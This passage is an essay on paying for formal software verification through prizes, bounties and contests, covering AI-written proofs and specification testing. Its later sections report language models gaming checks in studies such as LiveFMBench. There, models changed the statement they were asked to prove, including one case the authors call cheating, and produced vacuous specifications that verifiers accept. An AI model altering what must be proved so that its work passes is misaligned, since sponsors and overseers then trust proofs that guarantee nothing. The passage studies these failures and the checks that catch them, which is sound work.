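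AWS's own staff built Autoharness, so its 11,970 results can't be credited to the rewards. The rewards deserve part of the credit for the hand-written contracts, although Amazon's staff wrote some of those. They may also have helped to bring in tools. Of the seven tools that Le Blanc and Lam describe as approved or under consideration, six came from outside Amazon, and a reward gives a tool's developers a public problem on which to demonstrate it. The hand-written work also helped persuade Rust's language team to accept contracts as an experimental feature. The organisers had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of this would have happened without the money. Cook and colleagues found that money alone didn't attract contributors, who also needed tasks of varying difficulty, clear documentation and worked examples. Legal agreements with outside institutions took months.

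### A contest that found few bugs

The verification work hasn't uncovered any previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability in the library. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that Rust's existing testing works well, and they see the guarantee as the main product. Le Blanc and Lam suggest another possible explanation, which is that people trying to prove code correct may be less likely to notice errors in it. They therefore recommend running bug-finding tools alongside the proofs. A sponsor with the same concern could pay separately for finding flaws.

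The work turned up some incorrect documentation, missing safety labels, and two bugs that Rust's developers have since fixed. Both bugs came from Challenge 15, which carried a $20,000 reward and covered operations that process several numbers in a single processor instruction. Nobody solved it with a proof. The Cryspen team wrote executable models of 565 of the operations and compared the models with the real operations on random inputs. Cook and colleagues call the result high-confidence validation and say it is not formal verification.

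At about $35 per operation, this looks like good value. It is also the largest reward that Le Blanc and Lam list for a solved challenge, and it was paid for testing rather than a proof. A sponsor who insisted on proofs would have rejected the submission and might have missed both bugs. But someone who later builds a system from components labelled "verified" needs to know which ones have a proof. The contest records the method used, and any sponsor who accepts more than one kind of evidence should do the same.

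Two challenges require proofs that the library is safe when several parts of a program run at once. One covers the basic operations on shared values, and the other covers Arc, a tool for sharing data between threads. Each carried a $10,000 reward, and neither has an accepted solution. VeriFast can reason about simplified versions of such code, but the real library relies on subtle rules about the order in which threads see each other's changes. Developing the missing methods would be a research project with a real chance of failure. $10,000 is not much to offer a team for taking that risk, though a larger reward might be enough.

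### Proofs without experts

The plateau in hand-written contracts reflects a shortage of people who can write formal proofs about software. DARPA, the American defence research agency, tried to get around this shortage in 2013 by turning the work into free online games. Its software translated parts of a verification problem into puzzles, such as adjusting a network of cables to improve the flow, and then turned the solutions into annotations that a verification tool could use. Players needed no training in logic, and because the tool checked their work, a careless player couldn't cause it to accept a false proof. However, the puzzles gave players no way to notice if the specified property was the wrong one to prove.

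AI systems now do this kind of work on a much larger scale. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem on the 123 open-source libraries mentioned earlier, which belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a formal property. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzz test could try them all.

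Because tests already existed, Anthropic could skip much of the work of deciding what to prove. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, an established proof checker, accepted them. Anthropic said the project took a few weeks. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the total at 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each test program. Nobody is going to read them, so trust in the result depends on whether the checker is correct and whether it checked the right statements.

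Those statements are narrower than the phrase "123 verified libraries" suggests. They cover only the parts of each library that the test programs reach, and a library could still have other bugs or give wrong answers without crashing. They also describe a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most servers and laptops use other processors, which need different machine code. Because the proofs are about the compiled code, they don't automatically apply to the version most people run. Where Claude fixed a bug, a proof about the fixed code doesn't protect anyone who still has the old version.

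The Rust contest produced 725 harnesses in fifteen months, and the Anthropic project covered 239 test programs in a few weeks. Harnesses and test programs are different units, and the programming languages also differ, so the two rates can't be compared reliably. But the difference in speed is large enough that sponsors should reconsider which proofs they pay for.

### What a prize is worth when proofs are cheap

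Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are among the best things to ask a language model to write, because if the model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. He expects cheaper proofs to make it worthwhile to verify far more software, including the growing amount that AI systems write.

A prize can become an expensive way for a sponsor to buy computing. Suppose a sponsor has 100 functions to verify and offers $5,000 for each. If contributors prove all of them, the sponsor pays $500,000. Now suppose an AI system can attempt each function for $100 and would succeed on 70. The sponsor could run it on all 100 for $10,000 and then offer $5,000 for each of the remaining 30, spending at most $160,000 in total. If it instead offered prizes for every function from the start, it would pay $350,000 for 70 proofs that anyone with the same AI system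 could produce for $7,000.

The sponsor should first try to get proofs cheaply from an AI system, then offer prizes for whatever is left. For example, Anthropic is publishing the specifications of targets that Claude failed to prove, and a sponsor could put a bounty on each one. Some may be false, in which case the sponsor should pay for an input that violates the specification. The list would go out of date quickly, because a function that one year's AI system can't verify may be easy for the next year's. A sponsor that leaves a bounty open too long could pay $5,000 for $100 of work.

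Contributors face this problem too. Someone who spends three months on a difficult proof might lose in the final week to a person with a newly released model. People with other options may avoid long challenges unless the sponsor pays for intermediate results. Firms with early access to the best models would then have the advantage, and some of those firms might also be the sponsors.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make human review any faster. If two reviewers had each spent an hour on each of the Rust contest's 450 pull requests, they would have spent 900 hours in total. Ten times as many submissions would take 9,000 hours, and contributors who can generate a contract in minutes have an incentive to send more. Cook and colleagues have tried using language models to turn written safety comments into contracts, but people still review each contract before it is accepted. Contests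 could soon be limited by how quickly people can read contracts, in which case extra prize money for proofs would mostly lengthen the review queue.

### Letting the checker release the money

A sponsor could avoid the queue by automating the decision to pay. It would lock the money in a smart contract, along with the exact statement to prove. A contributor would first publish a cryptographic hash of the proof, so that nobody could copy the proof and claim to have found it first, and then reveal the proof itself. If the checker accepted it, the contract would pay immediately. This would protect inventors from the kind of treatment Eli Whitney received. A 2021 proposal would apply the idea to mathematics, with a blockchain releasing a reward for each formalised proof.

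Automatic payment would have been a bad fit for the Rust contest, because contributors there write the contracts as well as the proofs, and a smart contract would pay for the subtraction function that accepts only 5. Automatic payment suits a job where the sponsor has fixed the whole statement and the contributor supplies only the proof. The warehouse cart could qualify if the sponsor writes both the description of the cart and the speed limit. Once the money is locked, the sponsor can't easily correct a mistake in the description or the limit.

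Mathematicians ought to be in the best position to pay prizes automatically, because they often agree on exactly what a conjecture says. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

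The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution since 2000. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that the institute still listed the problem as unsolved hours after the announcement, and that its president, Martin Bridson, said assessment takes time. An automatic prize would have paid out that weekend. A few hours' delay isn't a refusal, but Bridson also spoke of a long and difficult journey to real understanding. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said he didn't yet understand why the result was true, even though the computer is much pickier than he is.

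Automatic payment suits safety components better than mathematics in one respect. The sponsor of a speed limiter mostly needs to know that the limit holds, whereas mathematicians want to know why a theorem holds, which they may not learn from a machine-checked proof. The difficulty lies in the statement being proved, because perhaps three engineers have examined the description of the cart, far fewer than the generations of mathematicians who have examined the Riemann hypothesis.

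Proofs that run to millions of lines are impractical to check on a blockchain, where many computers normally repeat every calculation, so the checker has to run elsewhere and report its result. AGORA, a 2024 research system for verifying compiled programs, runs its checkers inside secure hardware and uses a blockchain to manage bounties and keep a record that the public can audit. Unvetted outsiders can do the hard parts of the work, including the theorem proving. The sponsor no longer has to trust the contributors or a committee, but must trust the hardware's manufacturer.

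## Paying for specifications

A sponsor can use a proof checker to decide who gets paid for a proof, but not for a specification, because no program can determine whether a specification describes what people want. A sponsor buying a specification doesn't already have a correct one to compare submissions with.

A specification can be too loose (permitting behaviour people would object to), too strict (forbidding behaviour they would accept), or both. "v ≤ 9 at every step" stops the warehouse cart from travelling at a legal 9.5 metres per second, but permits a cart that never moves. Excessive strictness tends to be noticed, because contributors with good code complain when they can't prove that it meets the specification. Nobody trying to win the prize has the same reason to complain about a loose one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*,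 point out that researchers mostly judge a specification by checking whether some code meets it, which can't reveal that it is too permissive. Expert review helps, but experts also miss subtle errors.

The crudest way to pay for specifications is by quantity. Certora, which makes a verifier for smart contracts, tried this in 2022. A specification for its verifier consists of *rules*, each stating one property. Under Certora's *Continuous Formal Verification* plan, anyone who contributed at least three good rules received $2,000, plus $500 for each further rule or issue found, up to $10,000 per project, which a contributor could reach with 19 rules. A rule counted only if the verifier proved it or the rule uncovered a problem in the code. As with the contracts in the Rust contest, somebody still had to decide which rules were good.

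### Scoring by injected bugs

In Certora's later contests, the organisers measure the quality of a contributor's rules by putting a fault into a copy of code they believe is correct and running the rules on both versions. A rule catches the injected bug, or *mutant*, if it passes on the original and fails on the copy. Programmers have long graded test suites this way.

In January 2023, Certora used the method in a two-week contest on Blockswap, a service for staking on the Ethereum blockchain. Code4rena, which runs contests to find bugs in smart contracts, hosted it. Code4rena's *Blockswap Formal Verification Contest with Certora* (2023) allots $16,500 (55%) of the $30,000 to rules that caught real bugs, $10,500 (35%) to rules that caught injected bugs, and $3,000 (10%) to participation.

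Contributors worked in private copies of the code so that nobody could take their rules. They received a few injected bugs at the start. Anyone whose specification passed on the original code and failed on these public bugs got an equal share of the participation money. After the deadline, Certora released further injected bugs and ran every specification on them automatically. Contributors who then changed their work without permission could be disqualified.

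The organisers had to keep some bugs secret because a contributor can write a rule to fit any bug that is already public. Zoid's *Practical Guide to Certora Formal Verification Contests* gives an example from a contest on the Uniswap exchange. The public bug sent a transferred token to the contract instead of to the recipient. Zoid, who had topped the leaderboard after nine contests, caught it with a rule that the recipient must own the token after a transfer. The rule is sensible, but someone who had just read the bug could write it in a minute without understanding the rest of the exchange.

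By 2025 Certora had moved most of the prize money to the hidden bugs. The table compares Blockswap with a contest on Blend, a lending service on the Stellar blockchain, using the rules Certora (2025) published for Blend.

| | Blockswap, 2023 | Blend, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for specifications | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Share for real bugs | 55% | 20% |
| Share for injected bugs revealed after the deadline | 35% | 70% |
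| Share for participation | 10% | 10% |
| If no rule catches a real bug | 78% injected bugs, 22% participation | 90% injected bugs, 10% participation |
| Points for a real bug of high, medium or low severity | 4, 1, 0 | 10, 3, 1 |
| Control of quality | Unreachable or undocumented rules don't count | Judges may strike out injected bugs that only low-quality rules catch |

One likely reason real bugs had a smaller share is that contributors could already earn money for them elsewhere. In Code4rena's *Blend V2 Audit + Certora Formal Verification* (2025), the specification contest was part of a $125,000 audit that offered $73,500 for serious bugs found by any method. To collect from the specification pool as well, the person who reported a bug needed a rule that failed because of it, a proposed fix, and a run in which the rule passed on the fixed code. In both contests, contributors each earned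 less for an injected bug as more of them caught it.

The judges also gained more discretion. A contributor could catch every injected bug with a rule requiring the code to behave exactly as it does now, but that rule would also fail whenever the developers made a harmless improvement. Certora asked contributors not to copy the contract's code into their rules, and said it would adjust future injected bugs to give high-quality properties their proper value. Contributors had 72 hours to correct the provisional results by showing that one of their rules had caught a bug. They had no comparable test for disputing a judge's view that a rule had little value, and the judge in these contests also makes the verifier.

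The latest contests with published results appear to be those for Blend and Aquarius, a trading service. Cantina (2025) also lists the Aquarius specification pool at $20,000. Certora (2025) reports that 21 participants wrote 996 rules for Blend, of which 229 (23%) caught at least one injected bug. For Aquarius, 26 participants wrote 1,627 rules, of which 456 (28%) caught at least one. If the judges had accepted all the Blend rules, they would have cost about $500,000 at the 2022 rate, before the cap.

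The scores don't show whether the other 767 Blend rules are worthless or protect behaviour that none of the injected bugs affected. One of the successful rules, which stated that a deposit followed by an equal withdrawal leaves the pool unchanged, caught three bugs. The $20,000 specification contest covered only five files, which contain about 7% of the lines in the wider audit.

### Three rules and five bugs

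A token transfer is simple enough to score by hand. The function checks that the caller owns the sender's account and that the account holds enough tokens. It then subtracts the amount from the sender's balance and adds it to the recipient's. In this example, the sender, the recipient and the contract have separate accounts.

A contributor submits three rules:

- *Delivery*: after a successful transfer, the recipient has exactly that many more tokens.
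- *Conservation*: a transfer leaves the total of all balances unchanged.
- *Authority*: an account's balance falls only if its owner made the call.

All three pass on the original code. The sponsor then makes five faulty copies, starting with the Uniswap bug.

| Injected bug | Delivery | Conservation | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the tokens to the contract itself | Catches | Misses | Misses |
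| Never reduces the sender's balance | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Doesn't check who is calling | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Gives the recipient twice the amount | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Takes the tokens from the contract's account | Misses | Misses | Catches |

Together the rules catch all five. If a contributor forgot about authority, the rules would catch only three, so in this case the score would reveal a serious gap.

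Now suppose a sixth copy blocks every transfer out of one customer's account. All three rules still pass, because they restrict what a transfer may do but don't require any transfer to succeed. Catching this bug takes a fourth rule, that an owner with enough tokens can transfer them, but the first five bugs gave the contributor no reason to write it.

A larger sample would be better evidence. Suppose the sponsor draws n bugs at random from some large collection, and the specification misses a fraction p of that collection. The chance that it catches all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect score, the sponsor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a score less than 5% likely. The largest value left is

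p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A specification that catches 20 bugs out of 20 could still have a miss rate of about 14%, since a specification that misses that many has roughly a 5% chance of a perfect score. With five out of five, the miss rate could be as high as 45%. To lower this limit to 1%, the sponsor would need 299 bugs and a specification that caught every one.

These limits apply only to bugs drawn in the same way. For its 2025 contests, Certora made some bugs by hand and generated others with a tool that makes small changes to code. That is a reasonable way to make tests, but the bugs aren't a random sample of the mistakes programmers make. Several bugs written by the same person may also test much the same thing, in which case 20 bugs provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

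The calculation doesn't apply to a hostile contributor. If a specification misses one bug in a thousand, a random bug has a 0.1% chance of getting past it. But someone who can read the specification and wants to hide a fault will look for that one bug, which will get through every time.

Injected bugs have revealed gaps in professional specifications. In *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, Ji (2023) altered the code of two formally verified projects and looked for altered versions that still met the specification. The projects were the Diem payment system and Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Ji confirmed 13 blind spots in the Diem specification and 21 in the TLS specification. Three other gaps in the Diem specification were harmless.

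A good specification leaves some things open on purpose, and these harmless gaps are a problem for a sponsor who pays by score. For example, the cart's speed limit doesn't prescribe how gently the controller should brake. A rule that did would catch more injected bugs but exclude better controllers. Ji used the projects' own test suites to help decide whether a gap was deliberate. If a test fails on code that the specification accepts, the developers presumably cared about the behavior being tested and forgot to specify it.

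### Paying for the gap itself

A sponsor can also let contributors choose the bugs. Certora did this with a small tutorial contract that runs a Borda election, in which voters give points to the candidates. In its *Reward Challenge*, Certora asked for a faulty version of the contract that the existing rules accepted and that affected the result of the vote. The contributor also had to supply a new rule that passed on the original contract and failed on the faulty one. Certora offered $200 for each of the first five missing rules. The challenge ended on 2 October 2023 and revealed more than five.

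The blocked account and the fourth rule from the token example would have met these conditions. The sponsor can check most of such a claim with a few automatic runs. The faulty version must pass the old rules and any that earlier contributors have supplied, and the new rule must give different results on the two versions. A person then only has to decide whether the fault matters. The sponsor also receives a repair with each claim.

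However, the new rule must pass on the original contract. If the original already blocks somebody's account, a rule forbidding this will fail on both versions and won't qualify. The scheme therefore needs a separate payment for real bugs, as the larger contests have.

An earlier version of the idea didn't need a correct original. In 2019, Livnev and Lundfall ran a workshop called *Formally verified EVM golf and reverse bug bounties* at the Ethereum conference Devcon 5. They asked participants to write contracts that met a given specification but were faulty in some other way. A sponsor could use this reverse bug bounty before anybody has written good code, but would have to work out which rule was missing from the specification.

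The workshop's other challenge was to write a token contract that provably met the specification and cost as little as possible to run. This also tests the specification, since entrants have an incentive to leave out anything it doesn't require. If the winning contract lacks a feature that users need, the specification should have required it. A sponsor planning a contest for components could run a cheap one like this first, just to see what entrants leave out.

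Paying people to find gaps in a specification provides the adversarial search that random bugs can't, but it doesn't produce a miss rate. If people find five gaps in a month, there could have been five in total or five hundred. The two methods work well together because a sponsor can use injected bugs to compare many specifications cheaply, then offer a bounty for gaps in the best one.

### Running a specification on right and wrong answers

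A sponsor that knows some of the right answers can test a specification without having any code to break. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. AI models read each problem in English and write a specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One part of the specification defines which inputs are valid, and another defines which outputs are correct.

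A simple example is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that only requires the output to point to a 20 would also accept position 3. Agarwal and colleagues expose this error by testing the specification on the list with the wrong answer, 3. They use four kinds of test: valid inputs and correct outputs, which the specification should accept, and invalid inputs and incorrect outputs, which it should reject. On average, a problem has 158 tests to accept and 76 to reject.

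Many of the most useful tests come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's programs. Hacks are also the main source of cases that a specification should reject. Because a specification is a logical statement, a computer can't always run it like ordinary code. The evaluator first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a test case. If that fails, it translates the specification into Rust and runs it.

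Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. The figure was 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 21.5% and 25.5% for three open models. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what a contributor could do today.

The results also show how a careless acceptance test would waste a sponsor's money. If specifications had been tested only on cases they should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%, and a sponsor would have paid for about 109 extra specifications, all too loose because they also accept cases they should reject. An AI judge wouldn't have been a safe substitute for the missing tests, because GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of the 191 faulty specifications of its own that it reviewed.

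*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar tests to specifications that experts had already reviewed. It collects 1,006 competition problems with specifications, code and proofs. The researchers built a tool, Post2Exe, that turns the part of a specification describing correct outputs into a program, and they ran these programs on thousands of wrong outputs. The wrong outputs came from flawed solutions written by a language model, automatic changes to correct code, and direct changes to the correct answers.

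Post2Exe could translate 85% of the specifications and found 60 that accepted wrong outputs. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification accepted −9 and −8, because nobody had written that a position must be −1 or at least zero. About 6% of the collection therefore contained an error of this kind after human review. The true figure may be higher, since the other 15% still relied on people reading them. (Agarwal and colleagues would call these specifications "unsound", while Xie and colleagues call them "incomplete". A sponsor who uses either word in its rules should define it.)

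The best model in *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5, wrote acceptable specifications for 57.16% of the problems, although it wrote correct code for 97.51%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 22.56% on specifications, compared with 77.8% in *Verus-SpecGym*. The two papers used different problems, and *VeriContest* gave models one attempt, whereas *Verus-SpecGym* ran them as agents that could test a draft on sample cases and revise it. A sponsor shouldn't assume its own contributors will succeed at either rate.

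GPT-5.5 did even worse at proofs, scoring 13.82%. This is consistent with specifications being harder to buy, because the proof checker reports each failure and a contributor can keep trying. On a sample of 200 problems, the model's success rate for proofs rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. A contributor with a loose specification gets no error message unless somebody has already thought of a test that the specification fails.

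The way the tests work matters as much as their number. Yang and colleagues test specifications written for the proof checker Rocq, and they count a correct answer as accepted only if a language model can prove that it meets the specification. The best model completed the proofs for only 50 of 164 specifications that experts had written by hand. A sponsor who paid on this basis would have rejected more than two thirds of the experts' specifications, even though a failed proof doesn't show that a specification is wrong. When a specification can be translated into a program, running it avoids most of this problem.

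### Safety properties with no answer key

Unlike competition problems, most safety requirements don't come with known answers or with solutions that thousands of people have already tried to break. A sponsor can still test a specification without knowing the best action in every situation, as long as it has some cases that everybody agrees are acceptable and some that everybody agrees are not.

For the warehouse cart, these are easy to produce. The specification should accept a run that peaks at 9.9 metres per second and reject one that reaches 10.05. If the sponsor also wants useful carts, the specification should reject a controller that keeps the cart still while deliveries are pending. The sponsor can also change the description of the cart, for instance by adding a ramp or a sensor error. If a submission neither covers the ramp nor states that it assumes a flat floor, the contributor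 has missed something important. This extends the contest methods, which so far have mostly changed the code and not its surroundings.

A biology lab is a harder example. Agreed cases would help block dangerous outcomes without blocking valuable research. The sponsor could use past experiments as cases to accept and known hazards as cases to reject. But a specification could pass by listing the known hazards, and the main worry is hazards that nobody has listed. The hidden tests might also be dangerous to publish, and contributors who couldn't see them would find it difficult to challenge their scores.

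People would disagree about many of the cases for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The sponsor could keep only the cases on which its judges agree, but it would then be testing the specification where it is least likely to go wrong. It could instead have experts assess each specification directly. Experts already do this at VerifyThis, an annual contest in which teams write specifications from ordinary-language descriptions, along with code and proofs. The French laboratory LMF (2026) reports that 24 teams took part this year. Experts can read that many entries carefully, but an open prize could attract thousands. Experts assessing specifications for the chatbot would also be deciding what counts as harm, as well as whether the contributor had described it correctly.

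## Submissions that pass the check without being safe

Suppose a sponsor wants a program that returns the largest number in a list. A contributor submits a program that always returns 0, together with a proof, and the checker accepts it.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to show how a valid proof can accompany a wrong program. Like a contract in the Rust contest, the specification has a *precondition* for the input, such as that the list isn't empty, and a *postcondition* for the result. A good postcondition requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it. If the postcondition only requires that the result isn't negative, a program that always returns 0 meets it, and the checker correctly accepts the proof.

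A weak postcondition is one of six flaws that can let a useless or dangerous submission through:

| Flaw | Example with the maximum program | A check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | The specification requires nothing of the result, so returning 0 passes | Reject any proof without a postcondition |
| Weak postcondition | The result must be 0 or more, so returning 0 passes | Run the postcondition on known wrong answers |
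| Excessive assumption | The precondition allows only lists of zeros, for which 0 is the right answer | Confirm that ordinary inputs such as [5, 3, 7] meet the precondition |
| Wrong model of the environment | The model lets whole numbers grow without limit, but the machine doesn't | Run the program on the real machine with extreme inputs |
| Harm that the specification doesn't mention | The program returns 7 and also sends the list to a stranger | Isolate the program, and specify everything it may do |
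| Error in the trusted base | The checker accepts a false proof that 0 is the largest number in [5, 3, 7] | Run a second checker that somebody else wrote |

The wrong model is easy to overlook because the code can look sensible. A program might find the larger of two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result is positive. This always works with unlimited whole numbers, but on a real machine it fails in the same place as the subtraction function in the Rust handbook. Subtracting −1 from the largest number the machine can hold typically wraps round to a large negative result, so the program identifies −1 as the larger number. A proof about the compiled code would have failed and exposed the mistake, provided its description of the processor was right.

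### Counting proofs with nothing behind them

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often proofs lack a useful postcondition when a language model writes everything. They reproduced a 2025 method by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in which the model writes code in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, and a tool translates the code into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short exercises in HumanEval, a common programming test.

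Dafny's verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval programs, or 99.1%. Only 86 of those had a postcondition, which states what must be true of a program's result. In 1.9% of the accepted programs, a postcondition referred to a condition or function defined in the accompanying specification. On two harder collections of problems, the verifier accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the programs, and 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs had such a postcondition. A sponsor paying $100 for each accepted HumanEval program would have spent $162,500, including $153,900 on programs with no postcondition.

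These figures are less damning than they look because the original method didn't require postconditions. Its example prompt contained none, and it put the expected answers in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore criticize the practice of reporting a single acceptance rate rather than the method itself. They also warn that a missing reference doesn't prove a specification is vacuous. A programmer can write a meaningful postcondition, such as "the result is twice the input", without referring to a separate definition. Conversely, a vacuous postcondition can refer to a named condition that is always true.

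Most of the programs did work. Of all the attempts, 92.6% passed HumanEval's standard tests and 77.4% passed a stricter set. But the proofs contributed very little to this. Programs with a postcondition had a pass rate 14 percentage points lower than those without one, although the model may have written more postconditions for harder problems. A sponsor can't treat a postcondition as a sign of good code.

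The check for a reference takes under 10 milliseconds per component, so a sponsor that requires separate specifications has little reason to omit it. Vempaty and colleagues added it to VCG, their system for producing verified code, after an internal audit in which about 27% of the accepted components failed it. They say that confirming this estimate would require the original records. The published version of VCG rejects any component without a reference, and on two collections of Rust problems the researchers counted only programs whose components had all passed.

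Some of these programs still failed hidden tests: 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) on one collection and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on the other. A weak specification is the obvious explanation, but the translation into Rust, the code connecting the components or the tests themselves could also be at fault. Vempaty and colleagues don't say how many failures came from each cause.

For the second collection, the researchers also examined the specifications of the 1,316 programs that had passed the hidden tests. They used Post2Exe to run the postconditions on wrong answers, and checked whether the preconditions were equivalent to the intended ones. Only 535 programs passed both checks, which is 35% of the 1,545 that a sponsor would have paid for based on the proof and the reference check. Some of the other specifications may be harmless, because a precondition that accepts more inputs than intended also fails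 the equivalence check. All the results come from one model, and VCG is the researchers' own system, so other contributors could do better or worse.

### Assumptions that leave nothing to prove

Code that always returns 0 can satisfy the full postcondition for the maximum program if the contributor adds the assumption that every number in the list is 0. The Rust contract that required both numbers to be 5 has the same flaw.

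An extreme version of this assumes something impossible, for example that the first number is both greater than 10 and less than 5. No input satisfies that, so the checker will accept any claim about what the program does. A sponsor can detect this with a *reachability check*, which tests whether any execution can satisfy the assumptions and reach the result. One way is to ask the verifier to prove something false at that point, such as 1 = 2. If the verifier succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

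A reachability check won't catch the assumption that all the numbers are 0, because some lists do consist of zeros. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, use a test that catches both kinds. Their benchmark has 400 problems in four programming languages, each with a hidden list of requirements that people wrote by hand, and it compares a submitted specification with these requirements by logical implication. The direction of the comparison depends on the part of the specification:

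- For a precondition, the intended condition must imply the submitted one. "The list isn't empty" doesn't imply "every number is 0", and [5, 3, 7] is a counterexample, so the submission fails.
- For a postcondition, the submitted condition must imply the intended one. "The result isn't negative" doesn't imply "the result is the largest number", so this submission fails too.

Qian and colleagues point out that verification can become artificially easy when a model writes its own specification and excludes valid inputs. Comparing that specification with the intended requirements covers every input, which no set of tests can do, but somebody must already have written those requirements. If the sponsor got the precondition backwards in this comparison, it would reward contributors for assuming more about the inputs.

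Some assumptions appear outside the precondition. Dafny lets a programmer mark a statement as true without proving it, or exempt a piece of code from verification. Most proof languages have similar features, since people need to leave gaps while they work. An acceptance test should list everything the finished proof takes for granted, and reject the submission if the list includes anything the sponsor hasn't approved.

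### Changing what has to be proved

A sponsor that writes the specification itself must still check that the submission leaves it unchanged. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open language models C programs that each contained a statement to be proved, and asked them to add the annotations a verifier needs. The models changed the program or the statement in 9% to 73% of outputs, depending on the model and the age of the problems.

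Many of the changes were harmless, as when one model replaced a variable with a named constant. But accuracy fell by about 20% on average when the researchers stopped counting altered submissions. DeepSeek-V3.2, answering without step-by-step reasoning, appeared to solve 37% of the older problems on a single attempt but actually solved 23%.

In one case, a model had to prove that every element of an array was 0. It changed the statement to allow a 1 at any position beyond about 16.4 million. The array has fewer than 100,000 positions, so the new statement is equivalent to the original. However, showing that the exception never applies was part of the task, and the model avoided this by writing the exception into the statement. Xu and colleagues describe this as cheating.

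Better models and prompts reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested models on 303 C functions. The models preserved the behaviour of the code in 91% of cases and the meaning of the preconditions and postconditions in 92%, so they changed what was supposed to be proved in about 8% of cases.

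The sponsor can solve this by keeping its own copy of the code and the statement, and taking only the proof from the contributor. Comparing the contributor's statement with the sponsor's by eye isn't enough. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows that a file can redefine a familiar symbol, so that a theorem doesn't mean what it appears to mean. The official tools Rute tried didn't detect this. If the sponsor also supplies the definitions, and nothing in the submission can change them or the statement, the sponsor doesn't have to rely on how the theorem looks.

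### Proofs of an easier problem

Setting the statement in advance doesn't help if it's the wrong statement. The best-documented examples come from the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects these problems, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean.

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev of Harmonic used the company's AI system, Aristotle, to prove a formal version of Erdős Problem 124, which had been open for nearly 30 years. When Nguyễn (2025) asked in an online discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was correct. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two fairly obscure 1997 collections, and its proof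 appeared to contribute nothing towards the harder one in the original paper.

Terence Tao, another mathematician, explained in a comment in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* that Erdős had left out a key condition in the later version, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found the solution within hours. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the question, though he called this pure speculation.

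If a sponsor had offered a prize for that statement, Aristotle's proof would have deserved it, since the proof was correct and Erdős really had posed the question. The sponsor would have thought it had bought an answer to a research question, when the result was about as hard as a competition problem. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns in general that proving a weakened formal version of a conjecture doesn't settle the one people had in mind.

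The formal statement of Problem 124 also had a mistake of its own. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection of Lean statements that Alexeev used, reports that it contained an extra assumption nobody had intended. By luck, Aristotle's proof didn't need it. The collection has 7,559 statements, and its maintainers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have corrected 291 that misrepresented the intended mathematics. They sort these errors by where they arose:

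- *Translation*: the original text was accurate and clear, but the formal version didn't match it.
- *Underspecified*: the original text relied on conventions that it didn't spell out.
- *Source*: the original text wasn't what its author meant.

At least 83% of the corrected statements had translation errors. This is encouraging for a sponsor, because someone who knows the formal language can often fix such errors without being an expert in the subject. Other kinds of error are harder to fix. For example, Erdős Problem 728, which Aristotle solved in January 2026 using an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro, was underspecified. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the website's wording was so vague that it wasn't clear at first whether Aristotle had proved the version Erdős intended. People later accepted the problem as fully solved, but a prize judge would have had to decide whether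 the proof qualified while a contributor waited to be paid.

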